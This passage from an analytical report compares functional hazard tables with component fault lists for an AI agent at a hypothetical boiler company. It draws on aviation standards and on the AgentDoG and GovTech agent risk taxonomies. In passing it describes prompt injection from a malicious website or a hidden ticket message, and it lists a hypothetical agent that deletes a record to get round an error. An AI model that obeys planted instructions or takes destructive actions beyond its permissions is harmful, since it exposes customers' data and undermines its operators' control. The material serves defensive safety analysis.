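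The FHA also determines whether developers can use the draft. In aviation, a severity rating leads to a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous the work must be. Level A is for catastrophic conditions, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. The draft covers learned components only at level C or below, and only if their models learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. If the boiler company followed the same rule, it could not give a learned model control of the recall marks, because losing a mark could be catastrophic.

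The draft leaves out information security and human factors, although groups within the committee have begun work on both. The presentation gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach. Conventional aviation development follows a V shape: engineers work down from requirements to a design, then back up through testing. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance adds a second V below the first for data, training and validation, making a W. The lower V provides "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. EASA will at first reject learned components at levels A and B. It also won't let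 developers assign a learned component a lower level just because the component is a small part of a larger system.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover AI that assists people or works with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). An agent that changes customer records overnight with nobody watching would probably fall outside both groups.

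*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) extends an FHA down to the level of a neural network. The FAA sponsored the research, but it is not FAA policy. The system is hypothetical and keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds a separate unit, where a neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. A flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

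| Level | No result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |
| Camera units together | Loss of correction data from all units | Hazardously misleading correction data |
| Neural network | A filter rejects unfamiliar images, so the network produces nothing | Slightly distorted images lead to wrong estimates |

The upper two levels list functional failures, which the researchers rate as catastrophic. The entries at the lowest level are closer to causes and lead to different repairs. One requirement is that developers train the network on all known, non-adversarial variations that could affect its results, and another is that the flight management system announce a failure if all three inputs disagree for ten cycles in a row.

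The researchers couldn't list faults for each part of the network, because such parts can't always be identified and traced to requirements. They therefore require the rest of the system to handle wrong results that training cannot prevent. But comparing the three inputs would not help if all three networks made the same mistake. Three copies of the model they used could agree on the wrong position in the dark, because its mean squared error was 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions. An engineer would learn about this weakness from the training and test records, since the failure condition "incorrect lateral steering" is the same day or night.

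The boiler company can't copy the lower half of this process. It rents its model from a provider and doesn't control the training data, so it has to rely more on limits and checks outside the model.

### Separating causes, behaviour and harm

A list of causes is more useful if it contains only causes. *AgentDoG* criticises earlier lists for treating prompt injection (planting instructions in what the agent reads) and unauthorised access as alternatives, when the first is a cause and the second is an effect. A single incident can involve both, so two analysts could file it under different headings. *AgentDoG* avoids this by classifying each unsafe run by its source (8 categories), the agent's behaviour (11) and the resulting harm (10).

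The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), has a similar structure. *Risks of agentic systems* explains that every risk in the framework's register must start from an element of the agent (a component, a design feature or a capability) and lead to at least one hazard. It must also have one of three failure modes: the agent itself fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. For example, if instructions on a malicious website make an agent leak data, the element is internet access, the failure mode is external manipulation and the hazard is a data breach. The register contains 46 risks, each with recommended controls and either a real example or an academic study.

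| Question | Functional table | GovTech | *AgentDoG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the problem start? | No column | Element and failure mode | Risk source |
| What went wrong in the agent's work? | Function and failure condition | Description of the risk | Failure mode |
| What harm followed? | Effect and severity | Hazard | Real-world harm |

Analysts who combine these lists have to account for two meanings of "failure mode". The ARC framework uses the term for who or what is at fault, while *AgentDoG* uses it for the agent's behaviour.

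Both lists could save the boiler company work, especially on attacks. But they classify harms by type rather than severity. In *AgentDoG*, leaking a customer's new address to a marketing firm and leaking it to her violent former partner would both be privacy harms. *AgentDoG* also gives each test case only one main source, which is awkward when an incident needs both a hidden instruction and an overly broad permission. GovTech advises organisations to keep only risks that research or industry cases support. This prevents speculation, but it would exclude a fault in the boiler company's own software that nobody has encountered before.

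### Three failures found by both routes

The next comparison traces three failures at the boiler company, starting first from the functions and then from the components. It is only an illustration, because the same person chose the failures and knew what to look for.

Suppose an agent takes the wrong list from a spreadsheet and marks the recall letters of the wrong 40 households as answered. An analyst who starts from the failure condition "perceive, erroneous output" asks who relies on the spreadsheet. From the answer, the analyst can rate the failure as catastrophic and add a block on the recall field, but can't tell why the agent took the wrong list.

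An engineer who starts from the components might test the program that converts spreadsheets into text for the model and find that it leaves out the tab names. The model then receives two unlabeled lists of households. This fault is specific and easy to fix, but someone who doesn't know what the company keeps in its spreadsheets would probably call it a formatting problem and leave it for later.

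The agent extends a service contract by a year, receives no confirmation and extends it again, so the contract runs a year too long. The analyst can use the functional table's entry for "call tools, malfunction" to identify the effect on the customer and derive a requirement that the database accept each planned step only once.

By examining the components, the engineer finds that the confirmation sometimes takes too long and that the tool program then sends the command again. GovTech describes a similar weakness, in which a database develops 30-second delays and a tool that doesn't handle delays and retries properly disrupts a batch of 100 requests. Examining the components can also show that the problem extends to other tools. If the mail tool uses the same retry code, it may send some messages twice, which the row about contracts would not show.

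When the database refuses a connection, its error message includes the agent's password. The program around the model saves the message in a log, and an outside company stores the logs. Someone at that company could copy the password and read every customer's address.

The functional route misses this because all ten functions work and the privacy row covers only the messages that the agent sends. An engineer who asks how each password could reach the wrong person has a good chance of finding it. But to judge its severity, the company has to work out what a thief could do with the password and which households that would affect.

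| Failure | What the functional route misses | What the component route misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong 40 households | The converter drops the names of the tabs | A family may keep using a dangerous boiler |
| Contract runs too long | Other tools share the retry code | The customer gets two extra years instead of one |
| Password in the log | The whole failure | How severe the theft would be |

The functional table still helps with the stolen password in one way. If the database stops anyone using the agent's password from changing recall marks, the thief can't clear them either. The company would have added that limit because of the spreadsheet error, without considering theft.

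### A cross-reference from functions to causes

The company can join the two lists by writing possible causes, sorted by component, beside each functional row. In the adapted example below, a dash means that nobody has identified a cause there, though one may exist.

| Functional row | Model | Instructions and notes | Tools | Permissions and passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive, erroneous output: wrong 40 households | Confuses two lists | Tell the agent to use the first tab | Converter drops the names of the tabs | – |
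| Call tools, malfunction: contract runs too long | Repeats the command without checking the record | Tell the agent to retry after a minute | Retry code sends the command twice | – |
| Call tools, inadvertent activation: agent deletes a duplicate record | Chooses deletion to get round an error | Rule against deletion is missing from a shortened text | – | Password allows deletion |
| Communicate, inadvertent activation: new address goes to a former partner | Doesn't notice who sent the ticket | Report template includes the full address | Mail tool copies in the sender of the ticket | Mail account can send outside the company |
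| No functional row: thief uses the agent's password | – | – | Error message puts the password in the log | Password works from any computer |

An engineer investigating a failure reads across its row, where each entry suggests a check. In the case of the wrong households, the engineer can look at the exact text the model received. If the tab names are missing, the converter is at least partly at fault. If they are there, the engineer can rerun the task without the instruction to use the first tab, just as the skills researchers removed a skill. If the error continues, the model is the most likely remaining cause.

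An automated tool might speed up this search. The one built for *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* matched the human reviewers' root cause in 111 of the 125 cases. But the boiler company's engineer would have a harder task, because the tool was given failures that people had already traced to a skill, along with a successful run for comparison.

Reading down a column is useful when a part changes. If the company replaces its mail tool, it has to review the tools column, but the functional rows and their severity ratings stay the same. This also limits ageing, since only the causes go out of date. The company can fill in causes for the catastrophic and hazardous rows first, then add them to the rest of the 40 rows when failures occur.

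The last row has no function because it belongs to the equipment level. The company should keep such a row for every password, permission and store of customer data, even if it can't think of a task in which the agent would misuse it.

### Which decisions need both lists

The functional table is enough by itself in early design, when the company is deciding whether an agent should handle recalls at all. Nobody has chosen the model or written the tools yet, so a list of component faults would be mostly guesses, but the effects of a missing recall mark are already clear.

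The functional table is also enough for setting **limits on authority**. To decide that the agent may change only one address at a time, the company needs to know what a bad command could do to its customers. The limit works the same way whether the command comes from a misreading, a bad instruction or a hidden message in a ticket. Somebody still has to test the component that enforces the limit.

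To **compare models**, the company can run the same tests for each row and choose the model that does better on the severe failure conditions. It doesn't need to know why one model repeats more commands than another. However, the comparison is fair only if the tools and instructions suit both models. Instructions that staff have spent months adjusting for the old model may make a better one look worse.

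The company needs the component list to know what to repair. If it knows only that the agent marked the wrong households, it may buy a more expensive model and connect it to the same faulty converter.

A security review also needs the list of component faults, because an attacker looks for a weak part, whatever function it serves. The reviewer has to know where each password is stored, what it allows and who can read it. The functional table also helps, because a permission that serves no listed function is a good candidate for removal.

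The functional table alone can't support a claim that two protections are independent. For complex systems that need functional redundancy, the FAA says that both an FMEA and a fault tree may be necessary to find out whether the redundancy exists. Suppose the boiler company adds a second model from another provider to check the recall spreadsheet. The functional table lists perceiving and checking in separate rows, so the two models look like separate protections. But if both get their text from the same converter, neither receives the names of the tabs. The company would find the shared converter in the tools column, and could then give the second model a copy of the spreadsheet from a different converter.
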